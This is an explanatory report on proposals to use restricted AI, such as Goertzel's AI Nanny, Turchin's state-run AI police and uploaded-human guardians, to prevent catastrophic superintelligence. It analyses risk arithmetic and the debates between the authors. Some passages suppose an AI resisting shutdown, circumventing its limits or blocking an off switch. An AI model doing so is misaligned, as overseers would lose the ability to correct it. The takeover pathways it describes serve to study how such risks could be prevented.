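# Using Limited AI to Prevent Dangerous AI: AI Police, Boxing Services and Human-AI Oracles

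## The problem these proposals address, and what counts as limited AI

Some AI safety proposals would have states, companies or groups of experts use deliberately restricted AI systems to stop anyone from building an AI that could cause a global catastrophe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early version, a guardian system called an "AI Nanny". Other proposals include AI police, AI inspectors working under a treaty, commercial services that isolate other developers' systems, expert panels that consult question-answering machines, and networks of AIs that watch one another.

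In this debate, a dangerous AI is one that could cause a global catastrophe if its goals are wrong or its operators lose control of it. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe the route to catastrophe that many authors have in mind. People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces a more intelligent successor, which produces another, until one is a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world against all opposition, and uses that lead in a way that causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.

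Researchers call the progression from seed AI to superintelligence a takeoff. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a slow takeoff as one that lasts years and a fast takeoff as one that happens within months or even minutes. A fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the control problem if nobody had already solved it. Such a takeoff may be impossible, since self-improvement could run into diminishing returns and stall, but the paper concludes that it would be imprudent to rule it out.

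### Local and global solutions

Much work on AI safety concerns one system at a time. Alignment research tries to give an AI goals that are good for people, and boxing means running an AI in an isolated environment with restricted contact with the outside world. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls such measures local solutions, because they affect only the AI they are applied to. A global solution ensures that no AI system anywhere is dangerous. Examples would be a worldwide ban that held, or a first superintelligence that prevented all later ones.

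If one laboratory builds a very powerful AI and solves all its safety problems, that does not change the software in a second laboratory. The second laboratory's staff may not know the method, may find it too slow and expensive, or may want something quite different from their AI. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposes improvements to boxing but concedes that some developers could decline to box their systems, out of neglect or malice. More generally, Turchin and colleagues say that a local solution nobody can apply globally cannot settle the course of history, because other AIs with different properties may keep appearing.

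A local solution therefore needs some way to spread. Turchin and colleagues describe two strong ways to spread it. An international agreement could oblige everyone to adopt it, or the first AI built on it could become the only power in the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. They also consider gentler methods. The team with the best theory of safety will probably not be the team that builds the first advanced AI, so it has to persuade the others, and it might do better by selling its method as a product than by publishing it. Builders have a selfish reason to buy, since they want their own machines to obey them. But a machine that obeys its owner perfectly will also obey an owner who has a dangerous plan, so part of the problem would remain even if every builder bought the method.

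Ordinary oversight has a similar gap. Barrett and Baum discuss review boards that would assess the riskiness of research projects and could forbid some of them. But a national board may have no authority over research in other countries, and any board can miss a project that its developers keep secret. A treaty could solve the first problem. Solving the second requires a way to find hidden projects, which is one of the tasks later authors propose for AI.

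Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions by how many powerful AIs would ultimately exist: none, one, many, or AIs with humans as working parts. All four groups need enforcement. Under a ban, someone has to detect violations, and a single ruling AI has to stop potential rivals. A network of many AIs has to restrain any member that starts to grow without limit. Even a superintelligence made partly of humans could give rise to a stronger AI that no longer needs humans.

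### How risk accumulates over many projects

The local-global distinction concerns what happens in other laboratories. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) also considers how risk accumulates over time. It starts by supposing that, from some point on, each AI development project carries some existential risk (a chance of ending humanity or permanently ruining its future). Humanity's chances of survival would then decay exponentially until something ended the period of risk.

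If each project causes a catastrophe with probability p, and n projects run, the chance that all of them end safely is

S = (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, S after ten projects is 0.98^10, or about 82%. It drops below 50% at the thirty-fifth project, and is about 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. No single project looks reckless at these odds, but a long enough series of them is almost certain to end badly.

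The formula also shows how little a local solution helps. Making one of the fifty projects perfectly safe raises the chance of survival from 36.4% to 37.2%, while halving the risk of every project raises it to about 61%. Even that only delays the danger as projects multiply, because a hundred projects at 1% each are about as deadly as fifty at 2%.

Dewey (2014) makes an earlier version of the argument in a set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion*, but counts uses of a powerful system instead. Over many uses, Dewey argues, a catastrophe through accidental misuse becomes likely. A careless instruction could lead a system with very strong planning ability to pursue sub-goals that serve almost any aim, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and this could cause side effects on a global scale. Whether n should count laboratories, training runs or questions put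 to a machine is therefore an open question, and the answer changes the result a great deal. Turchin and colleagues estimate that there were around a hundred AI teams in 2019, give or take a factor of ten, and that about ten large companies did most of the research. Few of those teams were building anything that could take off.

The formula assumes that each project carries the same risk p regardless of what happened in earlier projects. This assumption, called independence, is doubtful here because projects share methods, hardware and staff, which makes their risks correlated. In the extreme case, a single unknown fact about the technology determines whether every such AI is lethal or none is. If the probability that all are lethal is 2%, the chance of survival is 98% after one project and still 98% after a thousand.

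For a less extreme case, suppose the risk per project is the same for all projects and is equally likely to be zero or 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of surviving fifty projects is now 56%, because there is a 50% chance that the projects carry no risk at all. Fifty safe projects would also raise the probability that the risk is zero from 50% to about 89%.

People may also learn from experience, making later projects safer. If the first project carries a 2% risk and the risk falls by a tenth with each new project, the chance of survival levels off at about 82%. The long-run chance of survival stays above zero only if the risks of all future projects add up to a finite total. If the risk shrinks more slowly, say as 2% divided by the number of the project, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero, though it is still 91% after fifty projects.

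| Projects completed | 2% each | 1% each | 2% at first, a tenth less each time | 0% or 4% for all, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 82% | 56% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 82% | 51% |

Turchin and colleagues, however, report a model by Bostrom and coauthors of a race between competing teams, in which the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. If that is right, p rises as more teams compete, and the simple formula, which treats p as fixed, is too optimistic.

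Some critics reject this starting point. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016), the editorial to the volume that includes Dewey's chapter, describes a contribution by Bishop, which holds that machines will never reach superintelligence because they will lack consciousness, understanding and insight. On that view p is zero, so there is no risk to end. Müller himself says that plans to box a superintelligence or make it friendly assume it will be an agent with goals, somewhat like a person, and that this assumption may be false. But he thinks the consequences of superintelligence deserve study as long as it is possible.

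Dewey's argument is therefore weak as a forecast, since nobody knows p and the risks are surely not independent, but it is useful for testing strategies. Making some projects safer only postpones the bad outcome. To prevent it, a strategy has to stop dangerous projects or make the risk from all of them, including those run by careless and hostile developers, fall fast enough.

### Four ways to end the period of risk

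Dewey argues that any such strategy must work even if governments intervene, since they may nationalise, regulate or restrict projects. It must also account for the fact that controlling an advanced AI is harder than building one, and that many projects will be unable or unwilling to pay for robust control. Dewey thinks four classes of strategy could plausibly meet these requirements: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.

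International coordination relies on governments' power and their interest in survival. A recent example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main obstacle is trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to find when states would race or pause. In one of its four "worlds", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will keep racing to a risky victory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful because cooperation reduces two risks that a worried government wants to lower, the dangers of the technology itself and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage.

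The last class, another decisive technological advantage, covers a state or group that gains the power to stop dangerous projects by means other than AI. Turchin and colleagues mention nanotechnological weapons as a possibility. The remaining two classes use AI, and the difference between them matters for the rest of this report.

Turchin and colleagues describe a sovereign AI as a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a study of question-answering AI, lists sovereigns as one of three types of AI. An oracle only answers questions, a genie tries to fulfil its owner's wishes, and a sovereign acts on its own goals. An AI-empowered project, by contrast, is a human undertaking that uses AI to end the period of risk without giving the AI independent control.

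Suppose a hidden laboratory is training a forbidden system. A sovereign AI would find the laboratory, decide how to respond and act, and no human would need to approve or even know. In an AI-empowered project, the AI might flag a suspicious pattern of electricity use and estimate what the laboratory is building. Officials would then weigh the evidence, and a court, a police force or an army would act.

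The sovereign must have the right goals from the start because nobody can overrule it later, so the alignment problem must be solved in full before the strategy can begin. An AI-empowered project can use a more faulty machine, provided that people notice its errors and can switch it off. But it relies on people, who are slow and can be corrupt, and it gives whoever runs it a great deal of power. The distinction between the two can also blur in practice, because officials who approve every recommendation without reading it have effectively handed control to the AI.

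Turchin and colleagues also describe Dewey's distinction between a proactive first AI, which prevents other AIs from coming into existence, by pre-emptive war if necessary, and a reactive one, which only limits other AIs' takeoffs or makes them safe. Dewey thought an AI that cannot improve itself might give its owners either kind of advantage. The proactive kind is especially provocative because an American AI's attempt to block a Chinese one might count as an act of war under international law, and the mere intention to build such a system could invite a first strike. Keeping humans in charge does not remove that danger, since a foreign government may care little whether a person or a machine ordered the attack.

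Dewey's abstract presents the AI-empowered project as a category but gives no design for it, and does not mention policing, boxing or oracles. The 2014 slides come a little closer. In them, Dewey lists surveillance among the "radical solutions", along with a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values, but then judges that planning and enacting any complete solution is probably too hard. Others have supplied designs, most of which depend on AI that is limited in some way.

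### The ways to limit an AI

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, which proposes AI police run by one powerful state, Turchin uses a paradox to explain the appeal of limited AI. Engineering safety rules out creating a general AI that nobody can prove safe or test step by step, but without a powerful AI, nobody can stop others from creating a general AI. General AI must therefore exist and not exist at the same time. Turchin sees three ways for it to exist only in part. It can lack agency of its own, as when it merely extends a human mind. It can be less than fully artificial, for instance a copy of a human brain running on a computer. Or it can lack general intelligence and get its power from large amounts of data.

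Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an online essay against building superintelligence, sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or capability. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is extremely capable in one narrow field. The essay classes systems with one of these properties as the least troublesome and those with two as riskier but useful, and it proposes forbidding systems that have all three.

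"Limited" can thus mean several different things, and the proposals do not all mean the same one. It helps to keep five apart.

Scope is the range of tasks, data and places that an AI is allowed to deal with. General ability is how well it copes with unfamiliar problems across many fields. The two are easy to confuse. A broadly capable language model that a government assigns to read export records has a narrow scope, but its general ability is intact, and new instructions could put it to other work. AlphaGo, by contrast, could not draft a letter whatever its instructions. The term narrow AI properly applies to systems like AlphaGo, which are strong in one field and weak or useless elsewhere.

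Freedom to act is the ability to change the world without going through a person. Barrett and Baum use "confinement" for restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software that keep it from affecting the rest of the world enough to gain a decisive advantage. An oracle is confined because it can only give answers, and a boxed AI because it has no outside connection. Both can still affect the world through people, who may act on a bad answer or open the box. Turchin and colleagues also point to commercial pressure, citing the essayist Gwern's argument that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient.

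A less obvious way to limit an AI is to restrict how many times it is used. Turchin imagines an oracle that makes a fatal error once in 10,000 uses. If people consult it only 1,000 times, the chance of no fatal error is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. For the same total risk, an AI that answers a few great questions and then shuts down can therefore be much less reliable per use than one that runs all day. A 10% chance of disaster is still terrible, and the method suits a consultant better than a guard, which has to keep working.

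The fifth limit is on self-improvement. It blocks an early step in the chain that Barrett and Baum describe, since a seed AI that cannot make better versions of itself never takes off. But Turchin and colleagues cite the researcher Kaj Sotala for the view that an AI without this ability might still gain a decisive strategic advantage if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning military campaigns. This suggests that an AI-empowered project could gain useful power without self-improvement, and also that banning self-improvement is not enough to make AI safe.

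A system built from limited components is not necessarily limited itself. Keep The Future Human recommends combining many components, none of them close to general intelligence, into systems that are very general and very capable but whose actions people can still follow. If the connections between components become too fast or too complex for anyone to follow, each component may pass its safety test while the whole system behaves like the unlimited AI its builders meant to avoid.

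Limiting an AI can also make it worse at enforcement. Barrett and Baum list confinement and "AI enforcement" as separate safety measures. In AI enforcement, one or more AIs prevent others from gaining a decisive advantage. The enforcers must be motivated and able to stop the others, and more intelligent ones tend to be better at it. Most of the proposals would confine the same AI that does the enforcing. Whether a limited AI can be strong enough for enforcement depends on how much of the work humans take over.

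It is therefore useful to ask the same three questions about every proposal. The first is what the AI does, since reading satellite images is a far more modest job than deciding which laboratories to close. The second is what humans must supply, which may be legal authority, physical force, money or the judgement that the AI lacks. A scheme that looks safe because its AI is weak may require a great deal of all these. The third is what must already be true before the scheme can start. Some proposals require a treaty, some a world government, and others a lead in AI that perhaps nobody has. Each project that runs before such conditions are met adds one to n.

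## Goertzel's AI Nanny: a single guardian slightly above human level

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed putting one general AI in charge of the world's dangerous technologies for a limited time. Meanwhile, people would work out how to bring about a "Singularity" (a takeoff to superintelligence) that they want. The name refers to a nanny's temporary role in looking after children as they grow up.

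Goertzel sketches a general class of systems and leaves the engineering open. The Nanny would exceed human intelligence by about as much as humans exceed apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its software would contain an explicit set of goals, and it would choose the actions that it calculates will best achieve them. Its programmers would give it these goals in advance:

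- a strong inhibition against changing its goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a duty to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
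- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

This design uses only one of the five ways to limit an AI, the restriction on self-improvement. The Nanny has general intelligence, covers the whole planet, acts through its own robots and never stops working. In Dewey's terms, it is a sovereign AI because no official approves its decisions. Even the rule about majorities doesn't involve a vote, because the Nanny itself estimates what people would think.

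Goertzel calls this level of intelligence "mildly superhuman", which seems an odd term for a gap like the one between apes and people. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for anything above human level and "AI++" for a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. The Nanny would fall between the two. If it exceeded people as people exceed apes, they probably could not supervise it.

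The handover is also difficult. The Nanny must block technologies that threaten its work, yet someone has to build the more intelligent AI that will replace it. The Nanny therefore has to distinguish a suitable successor from a dangerous rival, and either may be smarter than it is. The goal, as Goertzel states it, also doesn't require the successor to be safe. He suggests that if people still have no safe design after 200 years, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But by then its instructions would already require it to hand over control, even without a safe successor.

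### Why delay superintelligence instead of banning it

Goertzel argues from five premises. First, halting technological progress is impracticable. Second, as technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, humans also become less and less able to monitor the technology and prevent disasters. Fourth, a Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would very probably launch a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. He describes the fifth as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain.

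The first premise seems to rule out the Nanny, whose job is to hold technology back. The third removes most of the contradiction, because a more intelligent guardian with worldwide surveillance could perhaps monitor what humans cannot. The fifth explains why Goertzel wants a delay rather than a permanent ban. He hopes that advanced technology will end scarcity, disease and death and greatly enhance the human mind, which a permanent ban would prevent.

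The journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) leaves open whether the Nanny would hold off the Singularity forever or only delay it until people understand it better. The paper responds to Chalmers, who had argued that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless something prevents it. One possible obstacle is a "motivational defeater", in which humans or human-level AIs lose interest in creating more intelligent successors or decide not to. Building a Nanny would be one way of deciding not to create them.

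In the 2011 essay, Goertzel also compares the Nanny with other futurists' recommendations. Ray Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", in which society gives up selected dangerous technologies and keeps the rest. Goertzel doubts that slow and unsophisticated regulators could enforce this without a Nanny. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted to give up far more, but Goertzel expects that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity and carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed going straight to a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humans however often it modifies itself. Goertzel would welcome one but says nobody has any idea how to build it. Hugo de Garis thought AI would more or less inevitably replace humanity and encouraged people to see this as desirable.

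Goertzel thus arrives at the Nanny by ruling out other options. He calls it "odious" in the way that government is odious, and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less so.

### The objection that a safe Nanny needs a solution to AI safety

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to the proposal in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. The Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve those problems, so it would be pointless if nobody could safely switch it on until all of them were solved. The delay would still have some value if only most of them had to be solved first.

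The chapter gave few reasons, as Goertzel complained in a written exchange with Muehlhauser, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser's replies there and in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) supply most of the missing steps:

1. An intelligent system makes plans to reach its final goals instead of following fixed rules for each situation.
2. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an advanced AI will want to improve itself, as people do.
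3. If its designers add a rule against this, a superhuman AI will see that it could do better without the rule and will look for a way around it.
4. Once it improves itself, its goals have to survive the changes, which is a central problem of Friendly AI.
5. The goals also have to be right in the first place, but what humans want is complex and fragile, and humans are themselves confused about it.

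Goertzel rejects the second step. He thinks engineers could probably build an AI well above human level without designing it for radical self-modification. The researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs will tend to seek resources and improve themselves, but Goertzel believes this holds only for AIs that compete with one another, which a lone guardian would not do. Muehlhauser answered that the argument does not depend on competition, and pointed to Nick Bostrom's version, in which some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. Goertzel accepted that such aims may be useful but denied that a carefully engineered AI would therefore adopt them, and the two did not reach agreement.

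Goertzel has a point about the third step. If the inhibition against self-improvement is itself one of the Nanny's final goals, the Nanny has no reason to circumvent it. But the inhibition then has to be worded precisely. The Nanny might buy more computers or design a separate, smarter machine to help with surveillance, and it is unclear whether either would count as rapidly changing its own intelligence. Its duty to stop dangerous technologies would give it a motive to read the inhibition narrowly.

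Goertzel's two sets of answers are also hard to reconcile. In 2011 he argued that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them, and that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, he doubts that a highly intelligent system can be driven strictly by explicit goals, and suspects that real systems will drift away from stupid ones. He may mean that only stupid goals are unstable. Even so, someone would have to show that a very intelligent system would not drift away from the goal of holding back the world's technology for two centuries.

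The objection would apply even if the Nanny never altered its own code. The Nanny would still have to predict what billions of people would think of actions they do not know about, and act on those predictions with control of the world's robots. It could interpret its duty to prevent threats to its work as a duty to prevent anyone from building an off switch. Goertzel concedes that specifying its goals is a tough problem without a perfect solution, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded. He wants people to get a feel for how it behaves before giving it too much power, but he replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after it takes over.

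A guardian could have an easier task than a Friendly AI, because it only has to keep the world safe for a while and doesn't have to work out the best possible future. Goertzel also wants his Nanny to abolish disease, death and scarcity, which removes part of this advantage. A Nanny that only had to stop dangerous AI would have fewer goals to get wrong.

The difficulty also depends on the kind of AI. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicitly written goals, like his OpenCog system, which would make it fairly easy to turn into a Nanny. He admitted that this might be much harder with an AI that closely copies the human brain, if its designers only weakly understood how it worked. But Turchin points out in *First human upload as AI Nanny* that most of the field's successes have come from neural networks. Engineers train these networks rather than writing out their goals, so Goertzel's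 reservation applies to them too.

### Weaker guardians

Turchin and colleagues describe four possible levels of AI Nanny, of which Goertzel's is the highest. Each level keeps different limits, so Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection applies more to some than to others.

| Level | Guardian | Limits | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distributed surveillance with little intelligence, which enforces a ban on self-improving systems | Narrow scope and low general ability | Hardly |
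| 2 | A very large AI that relies on stored knowledge and data | Weak at new problems and hard to improve | Partly |
| 3 | AI police, a network of narrow AIs | Each AI is strong in one field only | Hardly to each AI, perhaps to the whole network |
| 4 | Goertzel's Nanny | Restricted self-improvement | Fully |

The objection does not apply to the first level because the system has no grand goals to misinterpret. However, this level is also the least able to do the job alone. Cameras and monitoring software may reveal a suspicious data centre, but people must decide what it is and shut it down.

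At the second level, the AI would contain a large database of ready-made solutions, existing data about the world and new data from surveillance. Turchin and colleagues imagine a very expensive international project modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. They think such an AI would probably be rather safe, because its opaque neural network modules would keep it from improving itself and its enormous size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. Both safeguards are doubtful. Modules the AI cannot understand well enough to improve may be equally hard for its operators to check, and a program too big to copy today may be easy to copy once storage is cheaper. A guardian that relies on recorded knowledge is also likely to be weakest against new kinds of AI project.

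The parts of the third level, a network of narrow AIs, are clearly limited. Turchin and colleagues agree with Muehlhauser and Salamon that controlling the fourth level would pose exactly the same problems as controlling any other strong AI. They suggest that a weaker version might follow a "Goldilocks" path, strong enough to control research and weak enough for people to control, but they do not show that an AI could be both.

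### An emulated human as the guardian

Another way to avoid the objection is to use a mind that already has human values. Turchin and colleagues mention an "AI king", an upload (a software copy of a human brain) that runs faster than a living brain and governs the world, mainly to prevent other AIs. They place it at the second level, although human intelligence is not narrow. Turchin develops the idea in a working draft.

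The volunteer could be someone with long training in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety who is comfortable with operators copying and restarting the upload many times. Turchin expects the upload to understand instructions in context and to have familiar human failings. It would also struggle to improve itself, because its program would take up about 10^15 bytes, far more than its human-sized working memory could take in. Running it 1,000 times faster would raise its performance only by roughly the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3 in base ten and about 7 in the natural base. Since a faulty upload would probably not kill everyone the first time it ran, its makers could find and correct most errors in testing.

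The same draft lists many problems. Human beings crave power, become depressed, change their moods, resent imprisonment and usually do not want to be switched off. A slightly inaccurate copy might have almost human values and still cause a terrible result. Enslaving a person inside a computer is also an ethical problem. Turchin mainly proposes testing the upload and using narrow AI programs to keep its behaviour in check. But power could corrupt an upload, a risk Goertzel thought a machine would avoid, and a laboratory test is weak evidence of how someone will behave after years of ruling the world.

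Turchin responds to Goertzel's doubt about brain emulation by arguing that scientists know the human brain far better than any other general intelligence, since no other exists. Yet he concedes that researchers still do not know how the brain encodes memories and, after decades of work, cannot properly simulate even a nematode worm. Because uploading lags so far behind the rest of AI, he turns to a functional model, which would copy what each part of the brain does without copying its neurons. But a simple and effective model of the human mind would itself be the kind of general AI that the Nanny is meant to prevent.

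### Who would build it

Goertzel accepts that setting up a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the risks. He also recommends developing the Nanny through an open, international and democratic project, partly because its developers might otherwise secretly program it to obey only them.

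Turchin and colleagues are less hopeful. They think the Nanny may need a united world government, which is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. A disaster might change this, such as a computer virus that uses narrow AI to wreck infrastructure, or a self-improving AI that fails spectacularly before it becomes too powerful. Most countries might then hand over their sovereignty to the United Nations and force any remaining "rogue states" to join. The chance of a single international project may be disappearing, because many large companies already run their own projects and much of the necessary knowledge is public.

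The cooperative route makes the Nanny depend on the cooperation it was meant to replace. Goertzel dismisses a voluntary halt because rival states would not follow, but this route requires the same states to give one machine access to their surveillance systems and control of their robots. Governments that trusted each other that much could probably enforce a ban on dangerous AI themselves, at least for some years. The Nanny's advantage over a ban is that governments would have to agree only once, rather than keep complying. But this also gives them a reason to refuse, because they could not reverse the decision if they came to regret it.

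Goertzel noticed a related difficulty while arguing with Muehlhauser about research bans. He observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping other people's work takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. A Nanny would stop many people's work, so its builders would need an ironclad argument before they built it.

Weaker designs still face the political problem because they leave more of the work to governments. A surveillance network can enforce a ban only if the ban exists and police or soldiers can act on its alarms in every country. Alternatively, one party could act alone. Turchin thinks the most probable candidate is an American intelligence agency with narrow AI and the resources of a nuclear superpower.

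## AI police run by one powerful state

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, a 2018 manuscript, Turchin considers what one party might do alone. He calls the article pessimistic because he assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that the only way to avoid the danger is a global surveillance state built on narrow AI. The AI would be limited in its general ability, and people would make the decisions and enforce them.

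The plan starts from Turchin's paradox that general AI must both exist and not exist. He takes this way of stating a problem from TRIZ, an engineering method that looks for the central contradiction in a design task. He wants a powerful guardian partly because of the danger from AI laboratories, but also because of other risks. If humanity merely postponed general AI, he argues, it could succumb to something else, such as a biological catastrophe, which perhaps only AI-powered control of the whole world could prevent. His police would therefore have to monitor biology departments as well as large computing projects.

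### The four steps

Turchin's plan runs as follows:

1. A state gains a decisive strategic advantage and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take control of the world.
3. It creates a global surveillance system, the AI police, to control all possible sources of global risk, including unauthorised AI research.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

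He presents this as the logical course for a hypothetical "rational" agent, not as a recommendation, and says that carrying it out could be "both dangerous and immoral". It would mean starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only a superintelligence could ensure. He would much prefer all countries to set up a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks this unlikely unless an obvious but small threat, such as an approaching asteroid, prompts them to do so. He thinks even that committee would need AI police, so his misgivings concern the first two steps more than the third. He is bolder in his closing lines, where he writes that narrow AI could be "our only chance" to stop a hostile superintelligence.

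The first step requires a state to know that it is ahead. The United States led in nuclear weapons in the 1940s, but vague Soviet claims in 1947 that the secret was out left the size of that lead uncertain. Turchin contrasts this with Alan Turing's machine for breaking the German Enigma cipher. The Allies could probably tell that they were ahead in codebreaking, because an enemy with similar machines would have switched to harder codes. He concludes that a state must first win the contest for information, so that it can see what all its opponents can do. A state with such a lead might then pressure the others into accepting inspections, perhaps without a war.

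The Enigma reasoning works only if the enemy is not pretending to be unaware of the spying. A government that discovers a spy in its network may leave the network running and fill it with false reports, which will mislead the intruder while making it more confident of its advantage.

The state may also have too little time. Turchin thinks any decisive advantage from narrow AI may last no more than a year. In that year the state would have to notice its lead, confirm it, decide to act, prevail, and build a worldwide surveillance system. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) estimates that a sophisticated surveillance and response system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. If both estimates are right, the state could finish in time only if most of the system already existed when the takeover began.

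### Major and decisive advantage

Turchin's plan depends on a distinction he takes from Kaj Sotala. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) adds the major strategic advantage, a level below the decisive strategic advantage that is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophic risk here means one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more.

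Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" to describe AIs that turn against people, perhaps well before they could rule the world. Turchin applies it to states and says that most of the routes he describes lead only to a major advantage.

This is a serious problem for the plan. Sotala defines a major advantage by the harm it makes possible, but the ability to do harm is different from the ability to govern. He points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Several governments have had that ability for decades, yet none can find a hidden laboratory in a rival's territory and close it. Step two requires a decisive advantage, while narrow AI, by Turchin's own account, mostly offers a major one. Turchin hopes to reach a decisive advantage by combining several types of narrow AI in one very large project. He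 also concedes that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use could be. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that a smaller difference in power could mean a more violent conflict.

In Sotala's account of timing, two AIs could each win if they prepared for long enough, but the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance is best, even if that chance is slim. This adds to the danger of AI police run by one state, because governments could reason the same way. A state that expects to come under foreign AI police within a year may attack early, or it may respond to the plan by switching on a superintelligence that it knows is not ready, creating the kind of danger the police were meant to prevent.

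If neither superpower can know that it has an advantage, Turchin thinks both may hold back. By watching each other, they could then work as a kind of AI Nanny, though a much less effective one, since each would be tempted to rush towards superintelligence to break the tie.

### Why an intelligence agency

Turchin names the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Chinese government as the most likely places for such a project. A nuclear superpower already wants to dominate the world, or at least to stop anyone else from doing so. It has almost unlimited money for secret work, and it has sensors, stores of data, large computers and experienced researchers. It can also read everything that companies and universities publish while publishing nothing itself, so Turchin expects it to always be ahead of public knowledge. Government agencies have already used this one-way flow of information in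 cryptography.

His figures support the argument less than he suggests. He estimates that the NSA has about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion, and that Google had about 72,000 employees in 2016. Reading other people's papers is also less of an advantage once companies stop publishing their best methods.

The plan relies on a gap that Turchin saw in 2018, when narrow AI was advancing and general AI lagged behind. Private companies have since built general-purpose models that can do much of the analysis he had in mind, and an agency would now probably want to use one. The system would then be limited by the tasks it was assigned rather than by its general ability, so new instructions could switch it from finding illegal AI research to finding political opponents.

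Turchin thinks a state that tried to take over the world with narrow AI would more likely do so for nationalistic or sectarian ends than to prevent superintelligence, and that it might still underestimate the problem of superintelligence after it won. He nevertheless expects the winner to control other AI projects, because it would have just seen what AI can do.

### What the police would watch

The AI police would look for people and companies doing forbidden research. Turchin wants monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of such work, so someone must first identify all the centres. He also suggests spyware as one way to gain an information lead. Once the lead had served its first purpose, the police could take over the spyware to monitor computers. He says the system would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots.

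Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a scenario called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and surroundings in real time, and if something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a human officer. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. No one would need to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people type.

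The Panopticon catches people in the act, but Turchin also wants the police to predict danger from certain behaviour, as smoke signals fire. Ordinary police forces already try to predict where crimes will happen and which people are at high risk. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) forecast places using a model from earthquake research, in which each crime temporarily raises the expected number of crimes nearby, as a tremor leads to aftershocks. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot in which Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people at the highest estimated risk of gun violence and referred them to local commanders.

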